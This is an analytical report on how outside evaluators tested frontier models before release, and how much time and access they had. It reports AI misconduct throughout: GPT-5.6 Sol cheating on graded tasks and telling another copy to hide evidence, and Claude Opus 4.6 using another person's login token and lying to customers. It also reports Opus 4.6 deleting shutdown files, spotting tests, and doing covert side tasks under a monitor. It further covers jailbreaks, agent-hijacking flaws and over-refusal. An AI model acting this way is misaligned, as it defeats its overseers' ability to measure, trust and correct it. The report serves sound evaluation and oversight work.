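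OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to reveal whether METR's measurements might be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in its results, but METR had to trust them, since an outsider can't confirm from test results alone how a company trained its model. Readers had to take even more on trust. Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, said the published report left out details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces and some context about the report of 1 August, but that these omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions.

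With this evidence, METR could make a broader claim than before, covering models that did not exist yet. It concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create danger by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and operate beyond human control. When METR tested o1-preview, it had been unable to put a limit on that model's abilities.

That saved work in November 2025, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR could treat the model as a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 because it found no changes in design, training incentives or available tools that mattered for these risks. This shortcut depends on the developer disclosing any such changes.

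### GPT-5.6 Sol: three time horizons

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), so there was no doubt about whether METR had tested the right version. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up its coding agent and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR did not report how many days it had to test the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

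With o3, METR could score the cheating as failure and move on. With Sol, the result depended on that decision:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

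An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a time horizon below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which suggests a longer one. If the tester discards the four runs, the model has solved three of six, and the 50% rate suggests a time horizon of 16 hours. When a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, the scoring method can move the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the length of any task in the suite.

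None of the three methods measures how often Sol could do the work without cheating, which is what METR wants to know. Counting cheating as failure ignores the possibility that Sol could have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, which is too wide to be useful.

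METR therefore called none of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard method would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but that comparison is no more reliable than the 11.3-hour figure it is based on.

METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so with more time it might have reduced the cheating by changing the wording, closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. But the suite would still have had too few long tasks to give good estimates for a model this capable. Testers can't easily add tasks that take a professional several weeks during a window of only a few weeks, because they have to find out how long people need for them.

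### What METR concluded about Sol anyway

METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible, because a sudden leap would probably have shown up in those scores too. But it relies on the developer's figures and on the assumption that progress continued as before, both of which an outside test is supposed to check.

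METR concentrated on capabilities and paid less attention to whether Sol's aims matched its developer's. Its own observations and the incidents OpenAI reported showed that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were easy to see. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught them, it would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal use of the model, for telling METR about incidents and for not training the model to make its reasoning look better, since such training might teach it to hide its intentions.

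As METR recognised, the argument has a weakness, because catching clumsy misbehaviour reveals little about how much skilful misbehaviour went unnoticed. In one kind of incident, Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR also observed it reasoning a good deal about the test environment. METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It considered this "impossible to validate" with traditional testing before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

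### What more days and more access bought

The extra days mainly gave METR a better chance to tell whether a model was weak or its scaffold was poor, and gave OpenAI longer to respond. Six days with o1-preview were too few to determine why its agents failed. The longer evaluation of o3 produced a time horizon and an estimate of how often the model cheated, though METR still used simple scaffolds. The effect of time is hard to isolate because METR also improved its tasks and methods between evaluations, and each model was different.

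Access seems to have made more difference than testing time in METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The model's reasoning traces gave METR direct evidence on sandbagging, whereas a few more weeks with o3's outputs would not have shown what that model was reasoning about. The checklist supplied facts about GPT-5's development that no number of test runs could reveal. METR's results suggest that the traces were more useful than a fourth week of testing would have been.

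Deeper access also gave OpenAI more influence over what METR could publish. Because METR's report on Sol drew on confidential information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR said that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI has less financial influence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

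Neither more time nor more access solved the problem of models whose abilities exceed what the tests can measure. OpenAI said that it had put GPT-5.6 through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, but METR's measurement still failed. In its early evaluations, METR could rely on models being too weak to do serious damage on their own. As that becomes harder to show, evaluators have to ask whether the developer would notice and stop a capable model that misbehaved. The answer depends partly on how the company uses the model internally, which begins before an outsider's testing window and continues after it. For this reason, METR has since moved some of its work inside OpenAI.

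## ChatGPT agent: what government testers found and what was fixed

Tests of safeguards can change a product more directly than METR's measurements of ability, because a successful attack shows the developer what to fix. The best-documented case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code and work in a user's online accounts. Before release, AISI found ways around its protections against biological misuse. CAISI also found two security flaws, apparently after release. OpenAI says it fixed all of these problems.

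OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI still treated the agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, which meant it needed strong safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. One identified conversations about biology, and the other checked whether an answer was too dangerous to show. Staff could also ban users who kept making dangerous requests.

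None of these layers was reliable alone. The model by itself responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in another difficult set. An attacker had to get past every layer, and the testers mainly aimed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that does this for a wide range of dangerous requests.

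### AISI's four rounds

AISI began attacking the biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of the agent in July and GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI did not give the exact start date, so AISI had somewhere between seven and eleven weeks before the agent's release, compared with METR's six days with o1-preview. But AISI had less time with the agent itself, because it did its early work on o3 with an older set of safeguards.

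AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI reported on the day of release that it had patched all seven.

In September OpenAI cited more than a dozen vulnerability reports. This higher figure is compatible with the earlier one because it also covers GPT-5 and includes flaws in how OpenAI had configured its products. Some reports led to engineering changes, others to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies or further training of the monitors.

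AISI retested the safeguards as they improved, since each round began with a strengthened system. But on release day OpenAI had not yet sent AISI the updated system for further testing, so the public got the agent before AISI had checked the final repairs. AISI probably had the chance to check them within weeks, because the collaboration continued into August, but OpenAI published no retest result for any individual flaw.

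OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access, including a version of the model with some guardrails removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards on request and stopped banning the testers' accounts. This saved AISI a lot of time, because its testers could read why a monitor had blocked a message instead of guessing. Without this access, a criminal would have had much more trouble discovering the same attacks.

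By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who did the same. OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the access to non-public tools, but only OpenAI reports that there were seven flaws and that all of them were patched.

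### CAISI's two flaws

CAISI also had early access, but OpenAI has not published the date. It received prototypes for biological testing, with questions OpenAI supplied, and used its early access to the agent to learn how the system was built. It then tested the security of the released product.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack that worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

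OpenAI gave no date for the discovery either, but its description of CAISI's work implies that the flaws were in the product when it launched. Before release, several cybersecurity organisations had tried to hijack the agent through malicious text on web pages. Either they missed this combination or it did not yet exist in the version they tested.

CAISI's change of mind is a good reason to give testers time to follow up. A team that had to finish the same day might have recorded both flaws as harmless.

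NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the centre's work led to concrete security improvements but gives no details of the flaws.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safeguards against biological misuse | Security of the agent |
| Access | From May 2025 | Early access on an unpublished date, then the released product |
| Findings | Seven universal attacks before release; more than a dozen reports in all, including GPT-5 | Two vulnerabilities, apparently after release |
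| Repair | All seven patched by release day | Within one business day |
| Retest | Repeated rounds, but the final check was still to come at release | None mentioned |

### Repair and retest within a window

Testing safeguards suits a short window because the attack that reveals a weakness can also be used to test the fix. The tester sends the developer a record of the successful attack, and the developer reproduces it, makes a change and runs it again. If the attack now fails, that particular weakness is fixed, and both sides can know this on the same day.

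Engineers can correct a faulty setting at once, but retraining a monitor takes longer because they need new examples and must check that it doesn't start blocking harmless questions. Excessive caution was a concern with ChatGPT agent. In the campaign by experts with doctorates, the red-teamers flagged 25 cases in which the agent had been too cautious in a safe conversation about biology. OpenAI accepted some of this caution in order to catch more of the dangerous requests.

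A repaired safeguard may also stop the reported attack but not a slight variation of it. A thorough retest therefore repeats the old attack and searches for new ones, and the search may take much longer. FAR.AI, a research group that tested the agent for OpenAI, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, which let attacks past some of the defences but not all of them. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning.

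In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critic on the forum LessWrong questioned treating the repairs as reassurance, because after red-teamers found flaws and OpenAI fixed them, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The time skilled testers need to find the next flaw is a better guide to this than the number already fixed, and AISI has published some figures on that time.

### From ten minutes to more than seven hours

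AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems whose developers released them six months apart, at some point in 2024 and 2025. AISI calls them Model A and Model B and doesn't identify them, so ChatGPT agent may or may not be one of them. In both cases an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
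| Kind of attack | Already public | New and complex |
| Success rate of the attack | 98% | 89% |

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which AISI rounds to 40. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* overstates this result by calling it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. AISI measured only two systems, in one of the best-defended subject areas, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the progress "is not universal".

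Other AISI comparisons show uneven progress. Testers took about five hours to get prohibited biological help from one recent model, but 30 minutes to get it from another company's. With one model, they needed five hours to get biological help but only ten minutes to get it to break other rules. They broke the safeguards of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, in 20 minutes. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

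Xander Davies called the measure "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also counts how often the model complies, which doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. Still, a change from minutes to hours is too large to dismiss as noise. Davies attributed the change mainly to the companies' investment in defences, since AISI had found little sign that greater capability alone makes models harder to break.

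Seven hours of work fits within a two-week window, but a weakness that takes that long to find makes a failed attempt harder to interpret. In a simple model where a tester is equally likely to succeed in every minute and needs T hours on average to break a safeguard, the chance of finding nothing in t hours is e^(−t/T). If the average is ten minutes, the tester has only a 5% chance of finding nothing in half an hour. If it is seven hours, the tester needs 21 hours to reach the same confidence. After only half an hour, the chance of having found nothing would be 93%, so the tester would learn almost nothing from the failure.

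Testing takes longer when testers have to search again after each round of repairs. With four rounds like AISI's, 21 hours of searching in each comes to 84 hours, or more than ten working days for one person, not counting the developer's work between rounds. If the safeguards improved by another factor of 40, finding a single attack would take 280 hours on average, or about seven weeks of full-time work, which is longer than both the US and the European window. Real searches are less regular than this, and safeguards may not keep improving at that rate. But as safeguards improve, testers have to search for longer without finding an attack before that result is meaningful.

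More people and more computing power can make up for some of the lost time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also used automation to search for universal jailbreaks, spending over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time, according to its *GPT-5.6* system card. A thousand chips would take about a month to do that. Automation may therefore keep testing time manageable even as the work increases. However, software can search only for the kinds of weakness that its designers thought of or that it can discover by variation. Davies expected attackers to become more sophisticated as the defences improved.

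### Other flaws and later changes

AISI could have made the agent's biological safeguards almost unbreakable without noticing either of the two flaws CAISI found, because those flaws were in a different part of the product. Testing safeguards against one kind of misuse can likewise miss weaknesses in those against another, as the gap between five hours and ten minutes in a single model shows. A developer that invites testers to examine one danger learns little about the others, however long the window. OpenAI chose the questions for the institutes' biological tests, which kept the tests focused on a grave risk but limited what they could reveal.

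The product may also change while people are testing it. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, was testing ChatGPT agent on difficult biology questions when its behaviour suddenly changed. The agent had been working through long chains of searches and reasoning, but it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and on those questions it scored below o3. If SecureBio had seen only this version, it could easily have underestimated the agent.

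More changes were likely after release. OpenAI had switched off the agent's memory, restricted its network access and required users to watch it in sensitive settings such as their bank accounts. It said it might revisit each precaution, and it also planned a less restricted version for approved researchers in the life sciences. Removing a restriction can create a weakness that did not exist during the July tests and that their results therefore would not reveal.

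OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It relied partly on a quick response to limit the harm. It expected someone making a biological weapon to need the agent's help for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice the misuse, ban the user and repair the flaw. It invited selected researchers to report jailbreaks through a bounty programme and set up a team to fix them. A quick response is a reasonable defence against a slow biological project, but a weaker one against the kind of flaw CAISI found, since a thief who takes over a user's session could do the damage in minutes.

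By 2026 OpenAI routinely retested its fixes. It said that it reproduced each reported jailbreak in GPT-5.6, repaired the safeguard and tested it again, and that it would keep running automated attacks on the model for as long as it was in use. OpenAI had already concluded from its work with the two institutes that continuing collaborations could "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations".

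## Claude Opus 4.6: three working days for the UK institute

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on Thursday, 5 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside tester, received an early checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January, and another on Monday, 26 January, twelve and ten days before the release. AISI tested the model for three working days, and CAISI had one week.

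Apollo's dates mark the start of its access, while AISI's three days are days of testing. Anthropic did not publish when AISI got the model, so AISI's testing window may have been longer than three days.

### What AISI learned in three days

AISI had the model work in a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, but found none. The published summary does not give the number of runs, which matters because a small test can easily miss rare behaviour. For example, zero cases in 300 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

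AISI also compared Opus 4.6 with two earlier Claude models, and here the differences were large:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognized a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

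Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, but when AISI asked, it was better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use. Evaluation awareness was therefore probably becoming harder to see, though a tester who only counted the mentions would have concluded that it was becoming less of a problem.

The drop in refusals made the sabotage test more informative, because testers can't tell whether a model would have sabotaged a task it refused to do. AISI still warned that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research in extremely rare cases, or wait until it was confident of not being caught. AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios and hadn't tested other ways the model could cause harm. It tested an early snapshot, but later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model.

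### CAISI's week and a vending machine

CAISI tested the model's biology and cyber capabilities for one week each. Anthropic does not say whether both tests took place in the same week. In biology, CAISI and other parts of the US government examined whether the model could give experts accurate protocols and usable ideas, but the system card gives no results.

The cyber tests produced more results. CAISI had the model attempt hundreds of challenges alone and help specialists with real tasks. In the process, the testers discovered several new vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software, which CAISI planned to report to the software's maintainers. Some sessions lasted several days, so a tester running them one after another could complete only a few in a week.

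A week was enough for this because a vulnerability is real whether or not the model knew it was being tested. Tests of a model's intentions are harder to interpret, as Andon Labs found when it had Opus 4.6 run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Andon mainly wanted to measure ability, but noticed that the model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. In one case it promised a customer $3.50 and then decided not to pay. Andon had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximize profits and said that only its final bank balance would count, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the model's character and how much from the instructions. Anthropic still responded by warning developers against giving Opus 4.6 such single-minded goals.

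### Why Apollo gave no assessment

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning that the model did not blatantly pursue goals that conflicted with its developer's. But the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and endorsed a statement that its testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

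Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if a badly aligned model would have behaved worse. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction m of the situations it takes for real, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction r of the tests, its chance of getting through n of them without misbehaving is (1 − m(1 − r))^n. With m at 10% and 50 tests, that chance is 0.5% for a model that never recognizes a test and 60% for one that recognizes 90% of them. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence of good alignment if the model could not recognize tests, but very weak evidence if it recognized most of them.

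In this example, testers could make up for the lost information by running about ten times as many tests, which software can do quickly. But that works only if the model recognizes tests at random. If a detail in the scenario gives the test away, every repetition contains that detail, and a model that recognizes the test each time will always pass. The testers then have to write new scenarios and check that the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

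Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because it may think that nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 was more likely to delete files about shutting down AI systems than other files. This looks like self-preservation, but an analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it may have believed the files were fake.

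Apollo did not describe the experiments it had in mind, but they may have resembled Anthropic's own work on the problem. Anthropic's researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and used the difference in its internal activity to find a pattern associated with being tested. They then suppressed this pattern during their usual behavioural tests and compared the results with those from suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

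Suppressing one of the patterns made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above Opus 4.5's normal rate but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. In separate scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it almost never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

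This suggests that Anthropic's ordinary tests make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic also points out a more innocent explanation, which is that the model may recognize misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and it might do the same with real users. Even with the method, the model's internal activity in the blackmail scenario still often indicated that it knew it was in a test, although it almost stopped mentioning this.

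This work requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could not do it through an ordinary API. Anthropic could also reuse a method and a set of tests from its work on Opus 4.5. Apollo would have had to develop its experiments, run them and interpret the results in the seven full working days between the second checkpoint and the release. miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated it had less time to test than these dates imply.

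Apollo was being asked about the model's alignment, and declining to give a result was more honest than reporting that it had found nothing alarming and adding a warning about evaluation awareness. Readers could easily have taken a clean result as approval. AISI did much the same as that alternative, but it had a specific comparison with earlier models to report, and its figures on evaluation awareness were themselves a finding. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's reasons, since they reflect poorly on the time it had allowed.

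### What Anthropic tested itself

Most of the evidence on Opus 4.6 came from Anthropic. The company tested several snapshots of the model throughout the later stages of training, including versions without safeguards, but did not publish a start date or total duration. Its alignment assessment used hundreds of hours of expert time. In the main automated part, another Claude model ran about 2,400 investigations, covering roughly 770 scenarios three times each.

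Anthropic also had evidence from real work, which is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness. Its staff used snapshots of the model for ordinary programming, and an automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions. In one case the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It searched for a login token without asking its user for help, found one that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. Anthropic found no signs of systematic deception. During the week of 26 January, when Apollo got its second checkpoint, Anthropic was also comparing Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in conversations with outside users.

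This evidence is the main reason Anthropic and Apollo could reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. Anthropic could combine tests with observations from real use and studies of the model's internals, so it believed that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important alignment problems. Apollo had only its preliminary tests.

The slowest tests were of help with biological weapons, and Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot because they took longer. In one trial, it asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with the model's help. Graders counted critical failures, of which there could be up to 18:

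| Model helping the experts | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but the results also track the number of days the experts had. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the gap. Three trials can't separate the effect of time from that of the model, so this comparison is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less dangerous. The more important conclusion, that the result wasn't low enough to concern Anthropic, is better supported. The average was 6.6 failures, far above the 1.8 below which Anthropic would have been concerned.

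Anthropic had more difficulty showing that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five initially thought that the model could replace such a researcher, either already or within three months if it had better tools. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then counted the result as 0 out of 16. The five may well have been mistaken, but Anthropic did not report asking the other eleven to reconsider, and following up with only those who said yes can only lower the count.

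Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results "under time pressure", which could have let a misaligned model influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it considered its current training methods unlikely to produce dangerous goals and because it had found none in the model. The second reason is somewhat circular, since the finding came from an evaluation of the same model.

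In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a future Opus 5. The blogger argued that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal tests. The survey, which replaced tests the model had outgrown, is the clearest support for this view.

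### The windows for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Short outside tests were already normal at Anthropic. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen's compilation of system cards and other reports gives more detail on the later releases:

| Model | Release | AISI | Other testers |
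|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Access from 22 September | Apollo: less than a week |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 8 days from 13 November | CAISI: one-week window |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | CAISI: one-week window; Apollo: checkpoints on 24 and 26 January |

AISI got access to Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release, and Anthropic described the testing as having come at "fairly short notice". AISI got access to Opus 4.5 eleven days before its release. If its eight days of testing on that model were calendar days, they ended on 20 November and included six working days. AISI's testing time would then have fallen by half between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from six working days to three, rather than by five-eighths, from eight days to three. The comparison is still uncertain because the three days cover only the tests for misalignment. Anthropic's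 general description of the institutes' work on Opus 4.6 also mentions safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and AISI may have spent other days on those.

CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so a one-week testing window can involve much less than a week of attacks on a model.

Anthropic was not unusual in giving outside testers little time. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* notes that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before a launch.

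### Can a few days be enough for a modest step?

The best argument for short tests is that Opus 4.6 was already familiar from its predecessor, which had been in public use for ten weeks. None of the surveyed employees thought that the improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. If the earlier model was safe enough to release and the new one is similar, testers need to look only for important changes, which they can do in a few days because they already have the tests and the earlier results. AISI's comparison shows that this approach works, since it found large changes in refusals and evaluation awareness in three days.

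Anthropic's argument for the model's safety also rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is where its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published five days after the release, begins. METR had reasoned similarly when it treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5. On this view, outside testers check a much larger internal effort and don't need to repeat all of it. Requiring them to start afresh with every model would also slow releases considerably. The European norm of 20 business days would have taken up four of the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

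Apollo's refusal exposes a weakness in this argument, because a modest gain in ability can still have a large effect on the tests. Opus 4.6 recognized a single conversation as a test more than three times as often as Opus 4.5 did in AISI's comparison, although the two models were equally good at fixing software. Apollo had tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 only four months earlier, but it still could not get a meaningful result from its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6.

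Some of the model's gains over Opus 4.5 were large. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, the score rose from 37.6% to 68.8%. Anthropic also found the model significantly better at secretly completing a suspicious side task while a monitor read its reasoning, though it did worse than Opus 4.5 when it could not reason first.

Similarity to an earlier model is reassuring only if testers know the earlier model well. In a new kind of test, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate ordinary office software, and the model wrote instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Opus 4.5, which had been public for ten weeks, gave similar results in the same environment, so a comparison between the two models would have shown no change. Anthropic acknowledged that its new methods had revealed problems in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that it could not detect before.

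Gradual changes between models could also hide the crossing of an important threshold, a concern Anthropic raises about one of its biology tests. Someone who compares each model only with the last could approve every release and still miss how much the models have improved overall. This is a particular risk when releases are ten weeks apart and each gets only a short outside test.

A few days can therefore be enough to find out whether a model has become worse on tests that still give clear results. Here they were too few to develop new tests after the old ones had stopped doing so. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* makes a similar distinction between short access, which allows basic prompting and a search for obvious weaknesses, and longer access, which lets evaluators design, adapt and debug their methods.

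Apollo could do some of that work between releases on public models. But it could not know how the next model would respond to a new scenario until it had access, and it would still need the developer's help to study the model's internals. Anthropic was already testing snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, and access to those would probably have been more useful to Apollo than a few extra days in February.

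## Claude Mythos Preview: testing during a restricted release

Two months after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. The model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits for them. Anthropic feared that a general release would help attackers as well as defenders, so on 7 April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

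In a staged release like this, the testing window could end either when the first outside customers get the model or when anyone can use it. Here those dates were nine weeks apart, if the second is the 9 June launch of Fable 5, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as a "Mythos-class" model for general use.

### When AISI's access began

Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published the date on which AISI received the model. The British government tends not to disclose such details. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access to their newest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

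According to Anthropic's system card, the company's staff could use the first early version widely from 24 February. If AISI got access no sooner than they did, it had at most six weeks before the restricted release and fifteen before Fable 5. AISI must have started testing before 7 April, because the system card published that day already contained results from an unnamed outside tester that closely match AISI's, and AISI later called its work "pre-deployment testing".

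The New York Times reported that AISI released its findings six days after the announcement, but that interval doesn't show how long AISI tested the model. A leak may have left the testers with somewhat less time, since Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic brought the announcement forward after the model's existence became public.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

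AISI tested the model's hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an attacker has to carry out a long series of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment,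 because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems.

The ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Three successes show that such an attack is possible but give only a rough idea of how often it would work.

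### The same name, a stronger model

A month later, on 13 May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| AISI's report | Version tested | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| 13 May | Newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three to six could be luck. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes in twenty attempts almost one time in five. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and other tests also suggest it is more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found the early version very close to OpenAI's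 GPT-5.5, and the later one about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those tests include AISI's ranges, so the comparison is only partly independent.

Epoch AI also identifies the later version as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If that is right, the partners had already had a stronger model for six days when AISI's first report appeared, and for the next month AISI's only published figures described a weaker version than the one in use. Anthropic's system card mentioned that outsiders had tested an "early snapshot", but AISI's April report referred simply to Mythos Preview, so readers could not tell from it that AISI had tested an earlier version.

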